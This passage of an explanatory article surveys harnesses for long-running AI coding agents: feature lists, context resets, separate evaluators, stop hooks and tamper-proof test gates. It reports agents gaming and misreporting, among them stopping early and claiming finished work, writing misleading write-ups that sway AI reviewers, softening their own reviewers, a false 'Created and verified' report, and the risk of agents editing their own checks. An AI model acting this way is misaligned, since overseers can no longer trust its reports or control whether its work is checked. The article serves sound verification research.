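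Later sessions can compare the program with the list. A half-built website may look finished, but the agent can see that, say, 140 features are still marked as failing. Anthropic instructs the agent to change only the `passes` field and tells it in strong terms not to delete or edit the tests. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown document, although the format itself doesn't prevent them from doing so.

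### One session, step by step

Each later session follows roughly the same routine:

1. The agent checks which folder it is in, then reads the progress notes, the recent Git history and the feature list.
2. It starts the server and tests the basics. For the chat website, it opens a new chat, sends a message and waits for a reply. If an earlier session left something broken, it repairs that first.
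3. It chooses the most important feature still marked as failing, and builds only that one.
4. It tests the feature as a user would, by operating a web browser through a tool called Puppeteer.
5. If the test succeeds, it changes the mark to passing, saves the code in Git and updates the progress notes.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, say in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the harness starts another session if any features are still failing. One session can no longer end the project just because the website looks finished.

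The weak point is that the same agent builds a feature and marks it as passing. Anthropic reports that agents tested much better once they had browser tools and explicit instructions to use them, but gives no figures. The agents still missed some faults. For example, they could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, and features that used those boxes tended to have more bugs. Once a faulty feature is marked as passing, later sessions have little reason to return to it. If agents wrongly passed 5% of 200 features, the completed list would include ten faulty ones.

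The list also sets much of the plan in advance. It was meant to stop agents from dropping requirements, but Prabaker and Wilson say the first agent could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

The process is also slow. Each session after the first takes 5 to 15 minutes, according to the documentation for Anthropic's example code, which ZengLeiPro reproduces in *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours.

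### Context anxiety and fresh sessions

Starting each session with an empty context window also dealt with a problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Anthropic used in this harness. The model tracked how much context it had used, and when it estimated that it was near the limit, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even if it had plenty of room. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed this when the model came out and called it "context anxiety". Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise.

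Cognition tried telling the model not to wrap up early, and had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It also switched to a version of the model with a million-token window but used no more than 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. The usable space was still 200,000 tokens, so the early endings seem to have depended more on the model's estimate of its limit than on how much work it had done. Cognition published no counts.

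Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent continues afterward and its context anxiety can persist. A reset ends the session and starts a new agent with an empty context window. The new agent learns about the project from the files the previous one left. Anthropic does not explain why context anxiety persists after compaction. Perhaps the model still infers from a summary of many hours' work that it must be near the end.

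Resets add delay, use extra tokens and complicate the harness. They also depend on good notes. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes without being asked, but sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. When Cognition relied on those notes instead of its own memory system, performance fell. The feature list avoids part of this problem because the requirements stay in a file that agents are not supposed to rewrite.

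Later models also gained more from compaction. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, regardless of its compaction budget. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. A decline in context anxiety could explain these scores, but so could better summaries or better searching.

### Planner, builder and evaluator

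In November, Anthropic left open whether several specialized agents would do better than one general coding agent. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes an attempt to answer this question by using separate agents to build and to judge. Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic, had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Making a separate evaluator skeptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

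The first experiments were with web page design, where no test can settle whether a page is good. Rajasekaran wrote four criteria and gave them to both agents:

- **Design quality:** whether the page feels like a coherent whole.
- **Originality:** whether it shows deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, as do signs of AI design such as purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** whether the spacing, colors and typography are technically sound.
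- **Functionality:** whether users can find what they need and complete their tasks.

Design quality and originality counted more because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. The evaluator also received examples with detailed scores. It opened each page in a browser, took screenshots, scored the page and wrote a critique. The builder then revised its work. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

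After each round, the builder had to decide whether to refine its design or replace it. On a website for a Dutch art museum, it had a polished dark landing page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls. An instruction to reconsider can evidently get an agent to abandon a plan, even one that was going reasonably well. But Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, so a developer using this method should keep the earlier versions.

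The pages were already noticeably better than usual in the first round, before the evaluator had given any feedback, so some of the improvement must have come from putting the criteria in the builder's prompt. Doing that takes almost no time compared with hours of revision.

For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The planner describes what the product should do but leaves out detailed technical decisions, since a mistake in one could spread through everything built later. The builder then works on one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.

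Before each sprint, the builder and the evaluator agree on what "done" will mean. The builder proposes what it will make and how to test it. The evaluator can object that the scope is too large, a test is too weak or an unusual case is missing. They exchange files until they agree, and the builder writes code only after that. This lets the evaluator catch the builder's misunderstandings early, though both agents are versions of Claude and may share them.

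After the sprint, the evaluator uses the browser tool Playwright to click through the running application, and checks the server and the database. It looks for bugs and scores the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below a set threshold, the sprint fails and the builder gets a detailed account of what went wrong.

Prabaker's team tried giving the evaluator the full record of the builder's work but preferred a short, structured handoff, partly because the builder's reasoning can make the evaluator overconfident too. Greenblatt's experience at Redwood Research supports this choice. His agents sometimes wrote accounts that convinced AI reviewers that the agents had achieved something they had not, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. When agents started their own reviewers, their instructions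 sometimes led to softer reviews. In Anthropic's harness, a developer writes the evaluator's instructions and the evaluator tries the program for itself, which should reduce both problems.

### Making the evaluator stricter

A separate evaluator was not strict enough by default. "Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA [quality assurance] agent," Rajasekaran writes. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious cases, so it missed subtler bugs.

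Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changed its prompt to correct them. After several rounds, the verdicts became reasonable. But Rajasekaran does not report how many faults the evaluator missed before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A better test would plant known faults in several programs, as OverclaimBench did with its folders of files, and count how many the evaluator missed. It should also count how often the evaluator rejected sound work, because a prompt that demands more skepticism may cause false alarms and unnecessary repairs.

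The tuning may carry over to other projects if it corrects general weaknesses of the model. Prabaker said this was the aim, but the experiments centered on web applications.

### A game maker for $9 and for $200

For the main comparison, Rajasekaran gave Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program for designing and playing simple retro video games. The model ran twice, once as a single agent and once in the full harness.

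| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Specification | The original sentence | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Layout | Panels wasted most of the screen | Work area filled the screen |
| Playing a game | Characters appeared but ignored all input | The character moved and jumped, but could overlap a platform |

The single agent handed over a program that looked complete but failed at its main purpose because the code connecting the characters to the running game was faulty. Nothing on the screen revealed the fault.

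The agreement for the level editor alone had 27 criteria, and the evaluator found specific ways the program failed them. One tool was supposed to fill a rectangle with tiles but placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. The delete key did not remove a selected character's starting point, because the program required two selections and a click made only one. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker said the last fault had passed the unit tests, which check pieces of code separately.

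The evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in features that it had not explored thoroughly. Rajasekaran also got stuck in the finished game behind a wall too high to jump over. Like the single agent's version, the program didn't make clear that users had to create their characters before filling a level.

This comparison shows that the harness can produce a much better program, but not which part of the harness was responsible. The harness added a planner, an evaluator, agreements, a design guide and far more computing time. Its planner also asked for more than the original request did, so the two runs had different goals. A more informative experiment would give a single agent the same specification and keep sending it back to work until it had spent $200.

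Another reasonable way to spend the money would be to run 22 single agents for $198 and keep the best result. If each had a 10% chance of making a working game, and the runs were independent, the chance of getting at least one working game would be 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. Somebody would still have to play the games to find one that worked, so an evaluator might be worth having even if the rest of the harness was not.

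Rajasekaran built the harness, wrote its criteria and judged the results knowing which setup had produced each program. The evaluator's scores cannot replace an outside judge's, because they come from the system under test. Prabaker added that such scores are not very comparable across products and runs.

These demonstrations also started from scratch. Wilson considers the full pattern suited mainly to new projects unless developers test and customize it for an existing one. For existing products, Wilson describes a smaller cycle in which one agent proposes a change, then automated checks and people review it before it is merged.

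### Removing parts as models improve

Rajasekaran argues that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. Anthropic removed the resets first. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that with Opus 4.5 in the same harness, context anxiety "was gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". The game maker's agents therefore ran in continuous sessions with compaction.

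Other accounts suggest that Opus 4.5 may still have shown some context anxiety. Rajasekaran says only that the model "largely removed" the behavior. Prabaker attributed it to Opus 4.5 and said that it disappeared with Opus 4.6, which may have been a slip in a live talk. But Greenblatt also often saw Opus 4.5 finish just before its context window filled up.

These observations may be compatible, because Greenblatt gave his agents large, loosely specified tasks, while Anthropic's builder worked on one feature at a time, with criteria for each. An agent with a small, well-defined job may have less reason to stop early. If it did stop early, the evaluator would send the work back, and the developer might see a longer run instead of an unfinished program. None of these accounts gives a rate of early stopping. The evidence suggests that context anxiety decreased with Opus 4.5, at least in Anthropic's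 harness, but does not show that the model no longer ended work early in general. Researchers could test whether context anxiety persists by giving Opus 4.5 the same large tasks and varying how much context they tell it remains. If it does persist, the model should stop sooner when told that little is left.

Rajasekaran next tried to simplify the rest of the harness. A drastically reduced version didn't match the original results and made it hard to tell which parts mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6, released during this work, could build for more than two hours without losing coherence, so Rajasekaran removed the sprints and had the evaluator judge the whole application after each long build. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the builder started coding straight away and produced a program with fewer features.

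To test the simpler harness, Rajasekaran asked for a music production program that runs in a browser.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
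| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The first evaluation found that the program looked impressive but lacked several functions the specification explicitly required. Users couldn't move clips of music along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. After another hour of building, the second evaluation found that the record button switched on but didn't record anything from the microphone. Opus 4.6 had twice handed over partial work, even though it had stayed coherent throughout and no longer needed resets or sprints. Fixing the model's behavior near the context limit did not eliminate early stopping.

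The three evaluations together cost $10.39, or 8% of the total, while the second and third builds, which addressed the evaluations' findings, cost $42.77. An evaluation cost about $3.50 on average, so for a developer whose time costs $70 an hour, evaluations would pay for themselves if one in twenty saved an hour of work, leaving aside the cost of repairs. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worthwhile only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. A developer may not know in advance whether a task meets that condition.

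The evaluator could operate the music program but could not hear it. People who listened found the application well developed and the music poor. The run cost less than the game maker run, but it used a different model for a different task, so we can't attribute the saving to removing the sprints.

Anthropic has since made larger cuts to Claude Code. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the old instructions conflicted with each other or with users' requests. Anthropic moved the guidance on verification and code review into separate files that the model loads when it needs them, so the model has to recognize when its work needs checking.

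## Checks that must pass before an agent may stop

A harness can keep a run going until the work passes a check. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, made several changes to its coding agent, including adding such a check, and the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. Other developers restart the agent, ask a second model whether the work is finished, or run tests that the agent cannot edit. None of these methods guarantees that accepted work is correct. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) found that 23.3% of one kind of faulty work passed even tests outside the agent's control.

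The checks differ mainly in who judges the work and what that judge can see.

| Check | Who decides that the work is finished | What the judge can see |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder before exit | The agent that did the work | Its own history and any new tests it runs |
| Repeated sessions | A person, or a limit on time or money | Whatever the person examines |
| Evaluator without tools | A separate model | The conversation |
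| Evaluator with tools | A separate model | The files and the results of its own commands |
| Fixed test | A program | The files that the program reads |

### A reminder to check before stopping

LangChain used the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, throughout, and had AI agents read the records of failed runs and suggest changes to the harness (Trivedy, 2026, *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*). In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided that it looked fine and stopped.

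The new instructions told the agent to plan, build, verify and fix, and to compare its results with the request instead of with its own code. When the agent tries to finish, the harness now intercepts it with a reminder to check its work against the task. As with Terminus-KIRA's checklist, the agent still judges its own work, so it may repeat any misreading of the task.

LangChain also made its harness count how often the agent edits each file and, after a set number of edits, suggest that the agent reconsider its approach. Some agents had tried ten or more small variations on the same broken idea. The agent can ignore the suggestion and continue with its plan. The harness also maps the surrounding folders at the start, warns the agent when time is running short, and tells it that automated tests will check its work.

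The agent's score depended heavily on its reasoning budget, which controls how much the model thinks before acting. At the highest setting, the agent scored only 53.9% because it often ran out of time. One setting lower, it scored 63.6%. LangChain settled on the highest setting for planning and verification and the lower one for the work in between, which raised the score to 66.5%.

LangChain published no run with only the checklist removed, so it is unclear how much of the 13.7-point gain came from the checklist. Changing the reasoning setting alone moved the score by 9.7 points, but this can't be subtracted from the total because Trivedy does not give the setting for the original 52.8% run.

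The developers also tuned the harness on the same 89 tasks they used to measure it, and the whole gain is about twelve tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier version of the harness scored 59.6%, below the 62.9% the model scored with plain Terminus 2. Trivedy says LangChain had not repeated the tuning for Claude. If that explains the lower score, some of the gain came from fitting the harness to one model.

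### Restarting the agent

In July 2025, the developer Geoffrey Huntley described a cruder method. A one-line script starts Claude Code with a file of instructions and restarts it with the same file whenever the session ends. Huntley named it after Ralph Wiggum, the *Simpsons* character who keeps going despite every setback. Like Anthropic's 2025 harness, the Ralph loop gives each session an empty context window. Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* presents this partly as a way to avoid compaction and "context rot", in which a model's work gets worse as its context window fills.

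An agent in a Ralph loop can declare the project complete, but that ends only its own session, and the next agent examines the project again. Anthropic's harness had a feature list to show when to stop, but the basic Ralph loop runs until a person or a spending limit stops it.

The developer of a harness called Zenith compared a Ralph loop with four alternatives, one of them Zenith itself.

| Harness | How the work continues | Who decides that a part is done |
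|---|---|---|
| Single session | It doesn't | The agent |
| Ralph loop | Each session looks for gaps between the project and the request | Nobody; the loop runs to a fixed limit |
| Loop with a fixed plan | Each session does one item from a list written at the start | The agent that did the item |
| Loop with milestones | The harness plans each milestone in detail when it begins | An independent tester |
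| Zenith | A coordinating model can add workers or testers, change the plan, or stop | Automated checks, then testers that use the finished program |

The eight tasks included building a browser game, rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language, improving a chess engine and reproducing two research papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both attempted them. The developer ranked the five harnesses on each task, and Zenith had the best average rank. Zenith produced the best single run on five tasks, and the Ralph loop did so on the other three. Zenith cost less than half as much per task as the Ralph loop.

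The Ralph loop's repeated sessions beat the single session on every task. In the Git rewrite, the loop's score rose from 0.16 after the first session to 0.27 after the 36th, though it sometimes stalled or fell in between.

The fixed plan, modeled on Anthropic's feature list, did worse than the plain Ralph loop on all six tasks from outside benchmarks. The version with milestones recovered most of the loss, and the developer attributes this improvement to the independent tester. But this version also planned later, when more was known about the project, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

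Zenith's developer designed the comparison, ran it and supplied two of the eight tasks. Two equally good harnesses could easily split eight tasks five wins to three. The difference in cost is more striking, but it depends on the limit the developer set for the Ralph loop, which would otherwise have kept running.

### A separate model that reads the conversation

Claude Code's goal command keeps an agent working until a separate model accepts the result. Inventive HQ dates the command to May 2026. In an example from Anthropic's official documentation, *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a user who wants all the tests in one folder to pass types that condition after the command, and the agent starts work.

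The evaluator runs when the agent ends a turn, which is when control would normally return to the user. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Claude Haiku on Anthropic's own service. The model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- **Not yet met.** The agent starts another turn and takes the reason as guidance.
- **Met.** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
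- **Impossible.** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

The evaluator runs only when a turn ends, so a turn with a hundred tool calls gets one evaluation. If a subagent or a command is still running in the background at that point, Claude Code skips the evaluation and waits for a later turn that ends with nothing running. Some errors, such as running out of credit, also clear the goal, so a run can end without any verdict on the work.

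The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it sees only what the agent has brought into the conversation. If the agent runs the tests, the evaluator can read the output there. Anthropic therefore advises users to specify a measurable result, how the agent should prove it, and anything that must not change.

For the forty test files, "all files converted" would be a weak condition, because the agent might only say that it had converted them. A better condition would require the new framework's test command to list forty files and finish without errors. The agent would then have to produce output that the evaluator could compare with the condition.

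Having a fresh model check the work has an advantage over asking the agent "are you sure?", because the fresh model isn't biased by having made the earlier decision. But it still relies on evidence that the agent chose. When Kimi K3 compared the wrong frames of its game console, the conversation showed an exact match. An evaluator could have caught the mistake only by detecting that the frame numbers differed.

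The user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The agent reports its progress against the limit, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached it. No counter in the harness enforces the limit. Separately, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user if the agent keeps answering the evaluator for several turns without using a tool.

### Stop hooks

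The goal command is a ready-made stop hook, but developers can also write their own. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a stop hook runs whenever Claude finishes responding, even if it hasn't said the task is complete. The hook can be a script, a question to a model, or a subagent that can read files and run commands. Anthropic calls the subagent version experimental and recommends scripts for production work.

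A hook script blocks the agent from stopping if it exits with code 2. For most kinds of hook, any other error code lets the action go ahead, unless the developer has configured failures to block it. Many test programs exit with code 1 when a test fails, so a hook that passes on that code unchanged could let the agent stop with failing tests.

Claude Code overrides a stop hook that blocks the agent from stopping eight times in a row without a tool call in between. This prevents an endless loop, but an agent could end its run without passing the check by repeatedly answering that it had finished. Developers who use such a hook should record whether the run ended because the check passed or because Claude Code overrode the hook.

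An agent may be able to change the stop hook that checks its work. The hook's settings and the tests it runs may be in the project the agent is editing, and Claude Code normally picks up changes to the settings while it is running. Anthropic's guide shows how to block edits to protected files, but warns that a rule covering only the editing tools will miss changes made through shell commands.

### Tests the agent cannot alter

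*Bounded Loops*, from September 2026, describes a harness that makes this separation part of its design. Each step of a job has a worker, which is usually an AI agent, a program called a gate that judges the work, and a limit on attempts. The developer lists files that the worker must not change, including the gate's code and its reference data. An attempt goes as follows:

1. The worker edits the project.
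2. The harness checks whether any protected file has changed. If one has, the run ends.
3. The gate examines the project. It does not receive the worker's report or conversation.
4. The harness writes the gate's verdict to a log.
5. If the gate passes the work, the harness marks the step as done. If the gate rejects it, the worker tries again until it reaches the limit. If the gate cannot judge because one of its own files is missing or unreadable, the run stops with an error.

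The main theorem is that if the harness marks a whole job as done, the log contains a pass from the gate for every step. This holds because only one line of the procedure can mark a step as done, and that line runs only after the gate has passed the step and the harness has logged the pass. No condition in the procedure depends on the worker's own claim, so a worker that falsely reports success gets the same result as one that reports nothing.

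The theorem does not guarantee correct work, since a gate that passed everything would also satisfy it. The theorem also assumes that the software follows the procedure. A pass is an independent judgment only if the worker cannot write to the gate and the gate does not read the worker's account of its work. Even then, the same model may have written both the work and the gate and made the same mistake in each.

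Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that the process ends, provided that every call to the worker and the gate finishes. A single step stops after at most *m* attempts, where *m* is its limit. In a job with several steps, a failure may send work back to an earlier step and reset that step's attempt count. If the job allows *R* such repair rounds, the total number of attempts is at most (*R* + 1) × Σ *m_v*, where *m_v* is the limit for step *v*. For example, three steps limited to ten attempts each, with two repair rounds, could take up to 90 attempts. The bound does not cover runs waiting for a person's approval.

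The limit on repair rounds has to apply to the whole job. If each step had its own limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other while each still appeared to have repairs left.

### How often the gates passed faulty work

Bhardwaj and colleagues had a catalogue of 69 small jobs in fields such as law, finance, medicine and software. To test the gates, they damaged correct results in known ways and counted how many of the damaged results still passed.

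This exposed 47 faults in gates that had already gone through review. In one job, the worker had to repair accounts that did not balance. The gate checked that debits equaled credits and that every transaction had a category, so deleting all the transactions satisfied both conditions.

After the researchers repaired the gates, the gates accepted none of 209 faulty results, which put the 95% upper limit for the false-accept rate at 1.8%. But the researchers had tested the repaired gates with the same kinds of damage they had used to find the gates' faults. So they stopped changing the gates and tried a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content, such as a contract with all the required headings and nothing under them. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such results, or 23.3%, with a 95% interval of 14.4% to 35.4%.

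The original count was 21 of 67, but on inspection seven of the damaged results still met their requirements. For example, one job required tests to contain no fixed pauses, and emptying the tests had removed the pauses.

Neither 1.8% nor 23.3% estimates how often a gate would pass a typical agent's mistakes. The researchers chose the new damage to probe a suspected weakness, and agents may rarely hand in an empty contract. The researchers also wrote the jobs, the gates and the methods of damage. However, the jump from zero to 23.3% shows that a perfect score is weak evidence of a check's reliability when developers have tuned the check on the same faults.

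### Several chances to pass

Sending rejected work back gives the agent a chance to improve it, but also gives faulty work more chances to pass, and a single wrong pass ends the run. If a check passes a share *α* of faulty work, and an agent submits *m* faulty versions whose chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *α*)^*m*. With an *α* of 10% and five faulty submissions, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

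| False-accept rate | One submission | Five submissions | Ten submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 16.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 23.3% | 23.3% | 73.5% | 93.0% |

These figures assume that the agent never fixes its work. If it instead repaired half of the versions that the 10% check rejected, and the check passed all correct work, the chance of accepting a faulty version within five submissions would be about 18%.

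The submissions may not be independent either. Resubmitting unchanged work can help an agent if a model does the checking, because its verdict may vary, but a fixed test should give the same result on the same files. An agent can also learn from each rejection what the check requires, so its later faulty versions may pass more often than the first. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise this possibility but have not measured it.

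A record of success can look the same whether the harness allowed one attempt or ten. Recording the number of submissions would at least show the difference. A developer could also hold back a second test and run it only once, after the work passes the first.

### Reviewers who believe the write-up

Fixed tests are of limited use for judging a research report or the look of a web page, so developers often have a model do it. But Greenblatt's agents at Redwood Research sometimes swayed their reviewers with misleading write-ups or soft instructions. He also found that a reviewer's opinion of a run could have surprisingly little to do with how much the run had accomplished, partly because runs that cheated got less done but looked better.

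When a reviewer picks the best of several attempts, an attempt that cheats may win. In one project, Greenblatt had several agents try to raise a score in parallel, then asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatantly cheating, but the merging model did not clearly flag this in its summary. It acknowledged the cheating immediately when he asked, but by then he had wasted time having the model tune a mixture that included that approach.

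One remedy is for the developer to write the reviewer's instructions and tell the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions of the work. Greenblatt found that this gave a reasonable picture in fairly straightforward cases. Reviewers were also better at finding cheating when he told them which kind to look for, but that requires someone to anticipate that kind of cheating.

He estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to his own projects resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another, but designing them took human judgment. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project somewhat less accurately when the system running it had used periodic reviews to steer the work. He suspects this is because the work had become better at satisfying reviews in general.

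When tests can cover part of the task, the harness can require work to pass both the tests and a reviewer. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding the reviewer can't raise the false-accept rate, however bad the reviewer is. Suppose the tests pass 20 of 100 faulty results. A reviewer that believes every write-up would accept all 20, and a better one would reject some of them, but the other 80 stay rejected either way. The reviewer may, however, reject correct work that passed the tests. If passing either check were enough, a persuasive write-up could get work approved even though it failed the tests.

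### Criteria that leave something out

A more skeptical judge does not help much if the criteria are wrong. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* describes a developer who ran a Ralph loop without properly reading the specifications. The results were poor, and the specifications turned out to be "way off base", so more sessions would have produced more work toward the wrong goal.

In the accounting job, the worker's instructions forbade deleting transactions, but the gate did not check for deletions. The researchers fixed this by recording the original transactions and requiring all of them to remain. A check on the forty converted test files would likewise need to confirm that all forty still exist and that no tests have disappeared. To catch tests that can never fail, the harness could deliberately break the program and check whether the tests fail.

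Such omissions are hard to find by rereading a check, because each condition in it may be correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues also looked for them using AI agents from five products. They showed these agents a job's purpose and a correct result, but not the job's gate, and asked for changes that would satisfy the wording of the task while defeating its intent. The changes exposed 16 faults. One agent kept a contract's required heading but negated the obligation beneath it. Another split a password in two so that a scan for exposed passwords would miss it.

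Fixing a fault in one gate can leave the same fault in others. The researchers had already fixed a gate that accepted an emergency manual with headings but no content. They discovered a similar flaw in three other gates only when they tried the new kind of damage. One of the three had been accepting data-processing agreements with no clauses.

### Runs that never end, and correct work that gets spoiled

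If an agent can't satisfy a check, it may keep working for no benefit. Claude Code's evaluator can end such a run with an "impossible" verdict, but it has to base that verdict on the conversation. Greenblatt found that agents often declared a difficult result impossible without a clear reason. An evaluator that accepted such a claim would end the run too early, much as it would by accepting a false claim of success.

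A fixed limit is more dependable if the harness enforces it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their harness had checked the time limit only between attempts, so one job with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300. Enforcing the limits then showed that most were too short for repeated attempts. Of the 69 jobs, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but the researchers measured a median of 48 seconds for a single attempt by a real agent.

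A harness can save time by stopping when the agent no longer changes anything. In one test with a limit of ten attempts, a rule to stop after three unproductive ones in a row ended a completely stalled agent's run seven attempts early. But the agent may not be at fault. In another experiment, one agent failed all four attempts on every job, while three others succeeded on their first. The researchers had started the failing agent without permission to write files. When it did create a file, the file went in a different folder, and the agent reported "Created and verified". The gate correctly rejected the unchanged project, but more attempts would not have helped.

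Checks can also reject correct work, and the agent may then break it while trying to pass them. In the two rounds of testing, the repaired gates rejected none of 62 correct results in one round and none of 35 in the other. Because these samples are small, the true false-reject rates could still be as high as 5.8% and 9.9%, respectively.

Developers may be less aware of gates that reject correct work than of gates that let faulty work through. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six gate faults by hand before they built their larger test. The gates' documentation had disclosed three of the four faults that let faulty work through, but neither of the two that rejected correct work. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but developers may plausibly fail to anticipate some valid solutions.

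A Ralph loop can spoil correct work even if no check wrongly rejects it, because the agent looks for something to improve in each new session, including after the project is finished. Saving every version that passes a check limits the damage but does not protect a correct version that the check rejected. The harness should keep rejected versions too, at least until a person has looked at the result.
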